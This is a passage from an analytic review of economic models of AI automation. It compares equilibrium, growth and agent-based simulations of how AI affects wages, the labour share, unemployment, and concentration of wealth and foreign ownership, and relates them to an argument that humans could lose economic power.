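| Work that involves AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of it that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
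| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In Korinek and colleagues' model, AI directly affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 percent of American workers. As firms need fewer of these workers, their wage falls, closing half the gap to its market-clearing level each year. This is too slow to keep everyone employed, so firms also lay people off. A laid-off software engineer can look for work as an electrician, but Korinek and colleagues assume that searching outside her own group of occupations is only 17 percent as effective as searching within it in normal times, and 4 percent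 as effective in the extreme scenario.

In the extreme scenario, almost 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed by 2030. If wages adjusted immediately, their unemployment rate would be 2.6 percent, but the wage in cognitive occupations would be 42 percent below its path without AI. A model that assumes full employment can therefore show large losses for these workers if it reports their wages separately.

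The average wage depends heavily on how easily the economy can add capital. In the central version, a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3 percent, and the average wage in the extreme scenario rises by 9.7 percent. If the same price rise increases supply by only 1 percent, the wage ends up 9.2 percent lower than it would have been without AI. If capital is available without limit at an unchanged price, the wage rises by 30.1 percent. Lennox and Dixon make an assumption close to this last one, which helps explain why nearly everyone's wage rises in their results. The labour share falls in all three cases, to 41, 45 and 49 percent, so its fall depends less on the assumption about capital than the rise in wages does.

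In the extreme scenario, nearly all the additional GDP goes to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer worth about 9 percent of GDP would restore the income that cognitive workers lose. They also describe a worse case, in which capital is scarce and AI is only as productive as in the substantial scenario but replaces workers as often as in the extreme one. Compensating cognitive workers would then take 84 percent of the GDP gain. The model leaves out politics, so it cannot show whether a government would make such transfers.

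The starting labour share of 60 percent is a conventional figure, but Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports a record low of 53 percent for the second quarter. Measures of the labour share differ in what they count as pay, so the size of the projected fall is more informative than the level.

### What the reviewers objected to

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, thanks outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Pascual Restrepo, for commenting on a draft. Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Several had objected that AI might raise the return on capital, and the scenarios now include this effect. With a fixed return, total labour income in the extreme scenario would rise by about 17 percent instead of barely moving.

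Other objections remain open. The model doesn't follow individual workers, so it shows only roughly how losing a job harms them. It also omits the demand from building data centres. Some reviewers regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

Reviewers also questioned whether occupations that use AI heavily will shrink. They must shrink in the model because σ is set to 0.5. At that value, when AI helps a worker do a task faster, extra demand for the cheaper task absorbs only half of the labour saved. If σ were above 1, demand would grow by more than enough to absorb all of it. Cognitive employment falls in every scenario, but Korinek and colleagues cite estimates of σ both above and below 1, so this result is less certain than it appears.

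Anthropic's commercial interest could bias the results in either direction, since investors might welcome a forecast of 32 percent more GDP and legislators might react badly to 12 percent unemployment. The equations are public and mostly standard, so any bias would more likely enter through the inputs. One input, the share of work that AI affected in mid-2026, comes from data on how people use Claude. But users of the interactive version can replace the main assumptions with their own, and the published results don't make the industry look good.

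More than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of this effect is probably a lower bound, partly because new ideas don't improve AI in the model.

### Letting growth pay for better AI

In all the models so far, the modeller sets how capable AI becomes, and economic growth does not speed up its development. *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025), from a research organisation that studies trends in AI, instead makes AI progress depend on economic growth. The model belongs more to growth theory than to the CGE tradition.

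The link runs through effective compute, a count of computing operations that gives credit for better software. An algorithm that needs half as many operations has the same effect as twice as many chips. As effective compute *C* grows from a threshold *C*₀ to the level *C*₁ at which AI can do every task, the share of tasks it can do rises from *f*₀ to 1:

$$f=f_0+(1-f_0)\frac{\log C-\log C_0}{\log C_1-\log C_0}$$

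Nobody knows how much more compute full automation takes than the threshold does, so users of *GATE* choose the ratio. If AI can do 10 percent of tasks at the threshold, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 11 percentage points to that share when the ratio is 100 million, and 22.5 points when it is 10,000.

Automation raises output, and part of the output pays for more chips and for research into better hardware and software. The additional compute automates more tasks, which raises output again. This feedback loop can accelerate growth. The higher cost of building chips and factories quickly restrains the process, as do limits on energy and on getting rid of heat. A cap on the size of AI systems would slow later investment as well as the first round of automation.

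The tasks that AI cannot yet do also hold back growth. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and AI supplies unlimited labour for half of them. The economy's effective labour rises fourfold if all the displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks, but only doubles if none can. Once AI does 90 percent of tasks, effective labour rises a hundredfold with movement and tenfold without it. Growth therefore depends heavily on the last few tasks and on how easily people can switch to them. *GATE* allows only the two extreme cases, in which either all displaced workers move or none do.

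The model otherwise represents people as one representative household. An imaginary benevolent planner makes all the decisions, aiming to give that household as much satisfaction from consumption over time as possible. There are no market prices, so the model has no wages or interest rates and cannot produce a labour share. It can show how quickly human work disappears, but not what happens to the incomes of the people who did it.

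### Which of the six links the models contain

The models represent in detail the first link of the disempowerment argument, from AI taking over work to a falling labour share. Lennox and Dixon find that the share falls, as do Korinek and colleagues, although the two models use different countries, time horizons and assumptions about capital. Because the models have the same task-based design, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be.

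The models barely cover ownership, the second link. Lennox and Dixon expect Australia to rely on foreign investors, but they assume that Australians save enough to keep the country's net foreign assets constant relative to GDP. Korinek and colleagues calculate how much income goes to capital without modelling who owns that capital.

The third link, in which production follows human wants less, appears faintly in the Australian results. Spending shifts from consumption to investment, so industries that serve households, such as education and health care, grow more slowly than they otherwise would. But the household still receives the income from production. The link cannot appear in *GATE*, because the planner's only aim is to satisfy the household.

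No one in these models has political influence. The Australian model combines public and private consumption, and the government in the American model only taxes households to pay for research. The models also don't represent culture and everyday decisions passing to AI. A manager who checks the AI's advice and one who always follows it would both count as workers using AI if they cost the same and produced the same amount.

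The sixth link requires losses that reinforce each other and that nobody can reverse. *GATE* contains a powerful feedback between output and computing power, but human influence is not part of it. In the Australian model, the equilibrium depends only on the technology and the other inputs, not on past events, so removing the AI would restore the original economy.

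## What do agent-based models of automation add?

Unlike equilibrium models, agent-based models (ABMs) don't assume a central mechanism that balances supply and demand. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, 2024) defines them as models in which the computer works out each agent's situation from what happened in earlier periods. The order of events can therefore change the outcome, which it cannot do in Lennox and Dixon's Australian model.

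### One simulated period

Dosi, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Technological paradigms, labour creation and destruction in a multi-sector agent-based model*, list 18 events that take place in every period of their model. Some firms build machines, others use the machines to make consumer goods, and workers buy the goods. With an imaginary chair maker as the example, a period runs roughly as follows:

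1. The chair maker plans its output. It sold 1,000 chairs last period, so it expects to sell 1,000 again. Each worker makes 50, so it needs 20 workers.
2. It decides whether to buy new machines, which the machine builders advertise to it. Suppose a machine costs $120,000 and saves $50,000 a year in wages. The machine pays for itself in 2.4 years, and a firm whose rule is to recover its money within three years orders it. The firm pays from past profits or borrows from a bank, up to a limit.
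3. Job seekers apply to a few firms at random. Each firm makes an offer to its best applicants, who accept the highest wage they can get. Some vacancies stay empty while people are still looking for work.
4. Firms pay wages and the government pays unemployment benefit. Very profitable firms also pay their workers a bonus. In models that include shareholders, firms pay dividends too.
5. Households spend. They buy basic goods first, and those with above-median incomes save what is left until they can afford a luxury. Firms with cheaper or better products gain customers.
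6. Firms and banks work out their profits, pay tax and repay part of their debts. Firms that have lost their customers or owe more than they own close down, and new ones enter.

Suppose the chair maker sells only 800 chairs. It now expects to sell 800 again and already has 200 in the warehouse, so it needs 12 workers instead of 20. In Dosi and colleagues' model, it may dismiss the other eight only if it is making a loss. If it dismisses them, they have less to spend at other firms, which revise their plans in the next period, and nobody in the model knows in advance what the final outcome will be.

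### Where the money goes

Many ABMs of whole economies are stock-flow consistent, which means every payment is someone's receipt and every debt is someone's asset. The 2012 paper *Heterogeneous Enterprises in a Macroeconomic Agent-Based Model* describes this principle as the conservation of money.

For example, suppose a bank lends a firm $100, which the firm pays out in wages. The workers spend $85 on the firm's products and leave $15 in the bank. The firm now has $85 and owes $100. It can repay the whole loan only if somebody else spends $15 more than they earn. That could be another firm buying equipment, a household borrowing, or a government running a deficit.

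The accounting ensures that the $15 does not disappear, but it cannot determine who spends it. The modeller has to decide that by choosing a closure.

### When machines replace ten workers

In an example economy, 100 workers earn 1 each and owners receive 50 in profit, so output is worth 150. If workers spend 85 percent of their income and owners spend 35 percent, consumption is 102.5 and investment makes up the other 47.5.

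Machines now replace ten workers, whose wages become profit. These workers spend 8.5 less and the owners spend 3.5 more, so consumer spending falls by 5. If firms invest the extra saving, investment rises by 5 and output stays at 150.

If investment does not rise, firms sell 5 less and cut their wage bill by 5. The workers who lose this income spend 4.25 less, firms cut wages by another 4.25, and so on. The total fall in output is

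$$5\left(1+0.85+0.85^2+\dots\right)=\frac{5}{1-0.85}\approx 33$$

The results differ under other closures. The table also includes one in which the later losses come out of profits, and one in which the government borrows to replace half of every lost wage.

| What adjusts | Output | Wages | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 150 | 100 | 102.5 |
| Investment rises | 150 | 90 | 97.5 |
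| Wages bear later losses | 117 | 57 | 69 |
| Profits bear later losses | 142 | 90 | 95 |
| Wages bear later losses, government pays benefits | 149 | 89 | 101 |

The machines and the spending habits are the same in every case, but the fall in output ranges from nothing to more than a fifth. The figure of 33 is an extreme case, because firms whose sales collapse would be unlikely to keep all their profits. The example also holds prices fixed, whereas automation usually makes goods cheaper, which lets people buy more with the same income. A central bank could also cut interest rates to encourage investment.

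*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) studies the same shortfall with equations rather than simulated agents. In its model, workers spend a larger fraction of their income than owners do, so demand falls in proportion to the amount of automation. Each firm bears only part of that loss, so it has less reason to limit its own automation. In the example above, a firm with a tenth of all sales saves 1 in wages by replacing one worker. Total spending initially falls by 0.5, but the firm's own sales fall by only 0.05.

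The think tank New Consensus has built CrashLab, a simulator with a million households and 50,000 firms. Its introduction, *What happens when AI can do most jobs better than humans?*, presents a downward spiral of layoffs and falling demand as the problem to solve. Whether the spiral happens should depend on the model's closure, so modelers who start from this premise need to show that the spiral still occurs under other reasonable closures.

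Under the disempowerment hypothesis, the case with no slump may be the more worrying one. In a slump, firms lose sales when households lose income, so production still depends on people as customers. Without a slump, output holds up because firms' investment replaces household spending, so production could begin to respond less to what people want. That investment might still serve people later, if the new machines make things they buy.

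### Unemployment and household debt

*Technological unemployment and income inequality* (Carvalho and Di Guilmi, 2019) presents a stock-flow consistent agent-based model in which demand determines output. Labour-saving technology causes some workers to lose their jobs, and households, whose wages differ, can borrow to pay for consumption. Borrowing keeps up spending for a while, but households repay their debts before they save, and the accumulated debt reduces their later consumption.

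In Carvalho and Di Guilmi's simulations, technological unemployment could destabilise the economy. A larger profit share made income inequality more harmful to growth and to the business cycle. They also tried combinations of taxes, benefits and redistribution, but how well these worked depended strongly on how households and institutions behaved.

The model's design makes a demand shortage easy to produce. Carvalho and Di Guilmi consider only situations in which the economy has spare capacity, and they treat all firms as a single unit that cannot borrow. They leave a closer fit to real data for later work. They also put no limit on government borrowing, although they report that public debt never exploded in the simulations because the economy collapsed first. Their results support the claim that household debt can turn the loss of wages into a deeper crisis if spending limits output, but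 they don't show how likely that condition is.

A successor, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), keeps the same accounting but makes ownership of automated capital, rather than wages and credit, the source of inequality.

### New products that need more work

The chair maker's economy belongs to a family of models called "Schumpeter meeting Keynes", or K+S. *Agent-based Macroeconomics* (Dosi and Roventini, 2025) describes these models as combining Joseph Schumpeter's idea that innovation lets some firms drive out others with John Maynard Keynes's idea that employment depends on spending.

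In Dosi and colleagues' version, a major invention can do two things. It raises the productivity of machines, so existing goods need less labour, and it makes new industries possible. The new industries' products usually have more parts and take more stages to make. The labour needed for one unit of a product is proportional to

$$\frac{k}{A}$$

where *k* is the number of production stages and *A* is what a worker can produce at each stage. Suppose new machines double *A*, while buyers switch from bicycles that take 10 stages to motorcycles that take 20. Each vehicle then needs as much labour as before.

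Dosi and colleagues ran the model 100 times and measured the results over 400 periods. Unemployment averaged 7.3 percent, and everyone had a job in about 41 percent of periods. They conclude that no episode of deep technological unemployment occurred, which is surprising because unemployment peaked at 55 percent. They may regard the worst episodes as slumps from which the economy recovers, but a year or two of 55 percent unemployment would be a catastrophe in a real country.

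They attribute the generally good outcome to two conditions: new products keep becoming more complex, and wages rise in line with productivity, so workers can afford the new products. They call the second condition "Fordist", after the wage arrangements of the decades after the Second World War, and warn against applying the results to other periods. They believe both conditions have weakened since the 1980s. In a follow-up, *A complexity view on the future of work* (2022), they explored the model's behaviour with a meta-model, a simpler statistical approximation of the full simulation.

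Both conditions rule out part of the disempowerment argument by assumption. If wages keep pace with productivity, the labour share stays fairly stable whatever machines can do. And every additional production stage needs human workers, much as every new task does in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. An AI system that could build both the bicycle and the motorcycle would remove the protection.

The competition between firms is more useful for interpreting real evidence. Dosi and colleagues note that firms that adopt robots often hire more people, while studies of whole industries tend to find job losses. Both can be true, because adopters can take business from their rivals. Suppose two rivals employ 100 people each. One automates, takes most of the other's customers and grows to 120 employees, while the other shrinks to 50. A survey of adopters would show a gain of 20 jobs, although the industry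 lost 30.

### Which jobs people can move to

Losing a job does less harm to a worker who can easily enter another occupation. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues built a model around this point in *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019; journal version 2021). It represents the American labour market as a network of occupations, linked according to how often people have moved between them.

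*Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model* (2026) describes how the model works. For each occupation, the model tracks the number of employed workers, unemployed workers, vacancies and workers that employers want. Automation changes the last of these. Firms then dismiss people in shrinking occupations and open vacancies in growing ones, and the unemployed apply for jobs along the links of the network.

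Suppose two occupations each lose 100 jobs. In the past, people leaving the first usually moved into occupations that are now growing, while people leaving the second mostly moved into ones that are now shrinking too. The second group will probably be out of work for longer, even though both occupations were equally exposed to automation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found many such differences in their simulations, and concluded that retraining should concentrate on people who have few other occupations to move into.

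The modeller decides in advance how much demand for each occupation will change, so the model is informative about where unemployment persists but not about how much work AI will take over. It also relies on past job moves, some of which AI may make harder. For example, a typist could once become a bookkeeper, but there may be few such jobs to move into if AI does the bookkeeping.

*Skill and spatial mismatches for sustainable development in Brazil* (Bucker et al., 2025) added geography to the model and matched individual workers to jobs. It compared manufacturing-led and agriculture-led growth in Brazil rather than simulating a wave of automation. Manufacturing-led growth produced less unemployment, partly because workers in Brazil tend to change jobs within the same region.

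### AI systems that apply for jobs

A more recent model includes AI systems as job seekers in the labour market. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates 300 people and 25 firms. People find vacancies slowly, while each AI system without a job applies to five firms every period. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant, and choose a person over an AI system if the two cost the same.

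A firm can also replace an existing employee with AI, and does so if the saving over 12 periods exceeds the cost of dismissal, which is two periods' wages. AI that costs 70 percent of the wage saves 3.6 periods' wages, so the firm replaces the employee, but AI that costs 90 percent saves only 1.2 periods' wages, so the employee stays.

In the simulation, AI that costs 70 percent of a human wage raises unemployment by 4.1 percentage points. AI that costs the full wage raises it by 9.2 points, even though no firm dismisses anyone to use it. The cheaper AI raises unemployment less because it makes expansion profitable for firms, and people get some of the new positions. At the full wage, firms have less reason to expand, but AI still fills most vacancies before people can.

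The size of the effect depends on how much more firms can sell. Fofanah measures this with the elasticity of demand, ε, and gives a firm's *n*th position the value

$$1.2\left(\frac{8}{n}\right)^{1/\varepsilon}$$

in units of the human wage. When ε is 2, the 16th position is worth 0.85, so a firm would lose money by hiring a person for it. When ε is 8, it is worth 1.10, which covers a person's wage. With cheap AI, unemployment rises by 7.2 points if ε is 1.5 but only 0.3 points if it is 8. If firms cannot create positions at all, it rises by 23.7 points.

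AI holds roughly a third of all positions across these values of ε, including those where hardly anyone loses work. A statistic such as "AI does a third of the work" would therefore be a poor measure of how many people had lost their jobs.

Fofanah's numbers don't describe a real economy. They imply that about 28 percent of people are unemployed even before the AI systems arrive, which is far above normal. Wages are fixed, so people cannot compete by accepting lower pay. Demand for products doesn't depend on wages, so the model leaves out the shortfall in demand that drives Carvalho and Di Guilmi's results. Adding that shortfall would probably increase the job losses, while flexible wages might reduce them.

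### What equilibrium models leave out

The advantage of an ABM is that unemployment, weak demand and unequal households can all arise from the same rules and affect one another. For example, when a laid-off worker cuts her spending, a shop may close, its bank may then lend less, and a healthy firm may be unable to finance a new machine. Unemployment and unequal households do not in themselves require an ABM, since Korinek and colleagues' model includes unemployment and a CGE modeller can divide households into income groups.

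An ABM can also produce losses that outlast their cause. In Dosi and colleagues' model, workers gain skill while employed and lose it while unemployed. A worker who lost 2 percent of her skill each quarter would be about a fifth less productive after three years without a job. Even if the technology that replaced her then disappeared, her old employer might have closed, and other firms would prefer applicants with more recent experience. She could recover some skill if hired, because the model raises a new hire's skill at least to the level of the firm's least skilled worker.

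This dependence on past events matters for the claim that people could not reverse their loss of influence, because it shows how an economy might fail to return to its starting point after a temporary shock. But skills and firms can be rebuilt, and none of these models includes a political system that could stop people from rebuilding them.

This detail requires many rules, and Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona acknowledge that the rules can look arbitrary, especially in older models that served as thought experiments. They recommend starting the agents from data on real people and firms, or making the model follow real economic figures over time. The occupational network uses records of actual job moves. Dosi and colleagues instead check that their simulated economy reproduces broad patterns, such as richer households spending a smaller share of their income on basic goods, but many different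 sets of rules could pass that check.

### Language models as workers

In a conventional ABM, the modeller writes a rule for every decision, such as that a worker retrains whenever the expected gain in pay exceeds the cost of the course. To include a 55-year-old who has already failed one course and worries about failing another, the modeller has to add age, experience and worry to the rule. With a language model, the modeller can instead describe the person in ordinary words and have the model choose from a list of actions.

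EconAgent was an early example. *Shachi* (2025), which repeats its experiment, describes 100 agents who decide how much to work and spend over 240 simulated months, while fixed rules set taxes and interest rates. In *SimCity* (2025), language models make decisions for households, firms, the central bank and the government.

*Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It simulates 1,000 workers whose ages, occupations and wages match Chinese statistics. Each simulated year, a language model reads a short description of each worker and chooses whether she stays put, changes occupation, tries to learn AI skills or leaves her job. Fixed rules then determine the outcome. For instance, her wage rises by 21 percent if she learns AI skills and falls by 5 percent if she tries and fails.

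Over five years, the average wage of the top tenth of workers rises from 5.3 to 7.7 times that of the bottom tenth. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for complete equality to 1 for complete inequality, rises from 0.325 to 0.388. A training subsidy for low-paid workers somewhat narrows the gap between top and bottom but has no clear effect on the Gini coefficient.

Hu and colleagues also ran the simulation 30 times with and without AI, and again with workers who chose at random. The table shows the average ratio of top to bottom wages after five years.

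| Who makes the decisions | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| Random choice | 5.7 | 5.8 |

More than half of the increase from 5.3 to 7.3 happens without any AI. When workers choose at random, AI makes no clear difference. The finding that AI widens the wage gap therefore depends on the language model choosing as Chinese workers would.

The fixed rules also produce much of the result. A worker can receive the 21 percent increase repeatedly, so three successes raise her wage by 77 percent. The 21 percent figure comes from research comparing workers who have AI skills with those who don't, which is no reason to expect a new increase every year. Hu and colleagues found that the gap still widened without the increase, but by less.

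Under another rule, workers in the most exposed jobs have a 54 percent chance of leaving them. If the rule were applied every year and nobody replaced the workers who left, 180 such workers would fall to about four after five years. In the simulation, the number falls from 180 to one. Hu and colleagues credit the language model with flexible behaviour here, but the rule alone could produce nearly all of the fall.

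The model has no firms or vacancies, so it cannot represent AI reducing the number of jobs on offer. The paper fairly describes its results as "mechanism-based evidence rather than validated forecasts".

It is still doubtful whether the simulated workers behave like real ones, because the results depend on the researcher's choice of language model, which would not affect real workers. Replacing the language model with each of three others raised the final wage ratio from 7.7 to between 8.8 and 9.8, so this choice can nearly double the increase in inequality. *Shachi* likewise found that EconAgent's economy behaved differently with different language models.

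The wording of the descriptions may matter too. Hu and colleagues' prompt tells workers in highly exposed jobs that they feel anxious every day, so it builds in a reaction that the simulation might have been expected to produce. Between 93 and 97 percent of eligible simulated workers took up the training subsidy each year. Real training schemes rarely come close to that, because people have children to look after, distrust the course or never hear about it.

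Such uniformity is a known weakness. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, a 2024 study of an older system, found that the model's answers to some survey questions hardly varied. That is a serious problem for an ABM, whose main advantage is that its agents differ. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) takes a similarly cautious position. Choi and Choi (2026), in *Agent-Based modeling in financial markets*, call the use of language models in economic simulation "methodologically uneven".

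The most useful evidence would come from comparing the agents' decisions with those of real households, for example after a tax rebate. *HouseholdBench* (2026) tests language models' predictions of household behaviour this way. Realistic economy-wide results are weaker evidence. *SimCity* reproduces well-known economic patterns, but Dosi and colleagues also reproduce many patterns with simple hand-written rules.

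## Who owns the automated capital in these models?

Most simulations so far follow people's jobs and wages. As more income goes to capital, a household's position depends less on its work and more on what it owns. Suppose the richest tenth of households earn 30 percent of all wages and own 70 percent of all capital. With a labour share of 60 percent, they receive 46 percent of national income. If the labour share falls to 10 percent, they receive 66 percent, close to their share of capital.

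Ownership is already very unequal. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and think it is probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of those shares, and the poorer half own 1 percent. Housing makes up about 50 percent of the poorer half's wealth, and a cheap house does not help produce robots or computers. If automation mainly raises the income from shares, the poorer half will gain little from it.

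### How luck concentrates wealth

Wealth can become concentrated even if everyone is equally skilled and hard-working. *Effects of taxes, redistribution actions and fiscal evasion on wealth inequality* (Barros and Martins, 2025) uses a model with 1,000 people and no work or production. Each year, every person tosses a coin, and their wealth doubles on heads and stays the same on tails. After 100 tosses, someone with 60 heads is about a million times as rich as someone with 40, if both started with the same wealth and paid the same tax rate. About 28 of the 1,000 people would get at least 60 heads.

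Everyone also pays a fraction of their wealth in tax each year, equal to

$$A+p\,\omega$$

where ω is the person's share of all wealth. With *A* at 5 percent and *p* at −0.02, most people pay about 5 percent and someone who owns half of everything pays 4 percent. This small advantage is enough for one person eventually to own everything. If *p* is positive, so that richer people pay higher rates, wealth stays spread among many people. Paying some of the tax back equally to everyone also prevents the collapse, even when the rates favour the rich.

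Real fortunes don't double every other year, and real luck tends to last. Some households earn high returns for many years because they own a successful business or have better advisers. The main model in this section, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* by Leonard Wossnig of University College London, represents this by giving each household a return that differs from the average. On average, 92 percent of the difference carries over to the following year. A household that earns 5 percentage points more than average this year can expect to earn 4.6 points more next year, then 4.2, and so on. The total is

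$$\frac{5}{1-0.92}=62.5$$

points, which would eventually make it almost 90 percent richer than an average household that started with the same wealth and saved at the same rate. If each year's luck were independent, the advantage would be 5 percent.

Automation can strengthen this process by raising income from capital. Wossnig builds on *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2021), which argues that new technology increases inequality by benefiting owners of capital as well as highly skilled workers.

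### An automated economy with 2,000 households

The stock-flow consistent simulation follows 2,000 households, a firm, a government and the rest of the world for 600 periods of roughly a year each. Automation raises capital's share of tasks from 50 to about 95 percent. Households spend 85 percent of their labor income and 35 percent of their capital income. Each period, about 2 percent of households die and newcomers with little wealth take their place.

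The table shows how unequal wealth becomes without taxes, depending on how widely returns differ between households. The spread is the standard deviation of returns, and the middle row is Wossnig's central case.

| Spread of returns | Wealth Gini | Top 1% own | Top 10% own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.44 | 12% | 35% |
| 5 points | 0.63 | 24% | 53% |
| 7 points | 0.75 | 39% | 68% |

The simulation starts with a Gini coefficient of about 0.6, so in the central case the economy ends up only slightly more unequal than it began, despite near-complete automation. It also ends up more equal than the United States is today, by Trammell and Patel's figure. The rows differ because they assume different spreads of returns, so we can learn little from comparing them about the effect of automation. Wossnig reports that deeper automation makes wealth concentrate faster and further, but this result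 comes from runs where he ties the concentration process to capital's share of income.

In the model, an annual wealth tax of 2 percent lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.63 to about 0.15. A 30 percent income tax that pays for a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) lowers it only to 0.58. Wossnig concludes that taxing wealth reduces wealth inequality far more than taxing income does.

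That ranking is plausible, but the size of the effect is not. In the model, owners hand over shares at book value, the value in the company's accounts, no matter how many they hand over. In a real market, a large sale could lower the price, and shares in a successful AI company might be worth many times their book value. Tax avoidance in the model is also mild, shrinking taxable wealth by about 1.5 percent at a 2 percent tax rate, so it could hardly have changed the result.

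The tax also makes the government the majority owner of the country's companies, so the coefficient of 0.15 covers only what households still own. Residents may be nearly equal because most of the capital belongs to the state, and their influence over it then depends on who controls the government.

### When another country owns the AI

A second version of the model separates robots from AI. Routine workers use robots, cognitive workers use AI, and each group accounts for about half of output. Rival firms can build more robots, so competition lowers their return. An AI company's trained model is intellectual property that rivals cannot easily copy, so the company can charge more than its costs. Wossnig assumes the company keeps a quarter of the value produced in the cognitive half of the economy as rent, meaning income above what competition would allow. This rent is about an eighth of national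 output.

One parameter sets the fraction of the AI's intellectual property that foreigners own. At zero, the model resembles the United States, where the rent goes to residents. At one, the rent goes abroad, and the model resembles the United Kingdom paying an American or Chinese company.

In the British case, the foreign owner uses the rent to buy shares in British companies. Suppose it buys shares worth 13 percent of output every year while residents and the government buy shares worth 6 percent. If all capital wears out at the same rate, the foreign owner will eventually hold 13/19 of it, or about 68 percent. In the simulation, the foreign share settles at 69 percent.

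The table shows the foreign share of the capital stock under several taxes.

| Policy | Revenue, % of output | Foreign share of capital | Wealth Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax on robots or AI | 0 | 69% | 0.544 |
| 15% tax on robot income | 1.5 | 64% | 0.540 |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% | 0.535 |
| 30% tax on rent leaving the country, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% | 0.506 |

The robot tax does little because most of the lasting profit comes from the AI. An ordinary corporate tax raises almost nothing because the British firm pays the rent as a licence fee and deducts it from its taxable profits.

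The rent may also grow. If AI companies gain enough pricing power to double it to a quarter of output, foreign ownership reaches 82 percent. If they also take over a growing part of production, foreign ownership reaches 95 to 99 percent.

Even without any new human tasks, the labour share in the model settles at about 40 percent. Capital could therefore become much more concentrated, or much of it could move abroad, as the second link of the disempowerment argument describes, while people still earned a substantial part of the national income.

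### How far to trust the 70 percent

The foreign share of capital depends almost entirely on the assumed rent, which makes it rise. In an earlier experiment without the rent, foreigners start with 60 percent of the capital, and their share falls steadily to below 5 percent after about 170 periods as residents and the government buy new shares.

Whether such a rent will last is uncertain. Leading AI companies were still losing money when Wossnig wrote, and Chinese laboratories were giving away strong models that anyone could run. When competition removes the rent completely in his model, foreign ownership falls towards zero. A government that wanted to prevent the drift towards foreign ownership could therefore encourage competition instead of taxing the rent, though this would raise no revenue.

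The model also lets the foreign owner use its money only to buy domestic assets. If the owner instead takes all of its rent home as goods, it acquires no shares, but the country invests less and its output ends up roughly 25 to 30 percent lower. Wossnig therefore gives a range of zero to 70 percent for foreign ownership. In the mature economy, competition has pushed the return on domestic shares slightly below zero, so a real investor would be unlikely to keep buying them unless it wanted control of the companies.

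The foreign share follows mostly from the national accounts, and it varies by at most about 0.2 percentage points across 16 runs with different random draws. Differences among the 2,000 households determine how wealth is spread within the country, but a model with a single household would probably give a similar foreign share.

In Wossnig's model, output is always at its potential, so firms can sell everything they produce however little households earn, and the slumps seen in Carvalho and Di Guilmi's model cannot occur here. Wossnig adds unemployment in a later experiment, but only by dividing the same total wages among fewer workers, without affecting production.

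Wossnig's model leaves out the political response to public debt. Two of the systems he tests include a universal basic income but tax income at only 15 percent, and government debt grows to about 420 times per-capita output. If that is debt per person, as his comparisons with national output suggest, interest at the model's 2 percent rate would be more than eight times everything the country produces. Yet lenders keep lending, and no government raises taxes or cuts the payments. The result shows that the policy is unaffordable, but no real country would follow it for that long.

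Wossnig trusts the direction of his results more than their size. The most defensible result is that if a foreign company earns a large, lasting rent and reinvests it locally, it will own more and more of the country's capital.

### Would full automation concentrate wealth without limit?

Wealth inequality stabilizes in Wossnig's model partly because poorer newcomers replace agents who die. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to weaken similar checks on inequality. Today, heirs spend family fortunes, and people without much capital sometimes found successful companies. If AI systems do the work of entrepreneurs, the profits go to whoever already owns those systems. Trusts could also prevent heirs from spending what they inherit.

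Young people and poor countries would also lose their usual ways of catching up. A young worker can save part of her wage, and a poor country can import machines that make its workers more productive. Neither helps much when human work earns little compared with capital, so countries' relative incomes would roughly follow how much capital they started with.

Trammell and Patel think that even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But richer people tend to save at higher rates, and high returns would make that difference widen the wealth gap much faster. Suppose one family saves 90 percent of its capital income and another saves 80 percent. The first family would take about 145 years to double its wealth relative to the second if capital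 earned 5 percent a year, but only about 13 years if it earned 100 percent.

Richer people may also earn higher returns, because many of the fastest-growing companies accept money only from large investors. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Trammell and Patel concede that AI could narrow the gap in returns by making it easier to pool small savings or to value private companies. But they doubt the gap would disappear, and even a small one would eventually produce extreme inequality if nothing offset it.

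Their argument is about the very long run and includes no simulation. The arithmetic is convincing if the differences persist for generations and no government redistributes much. Both conditions are uncertain, especially the second. If a few families owned nearly everything, voters who still had power would have strong reasons to tax them.

### Would taxing the owners help?

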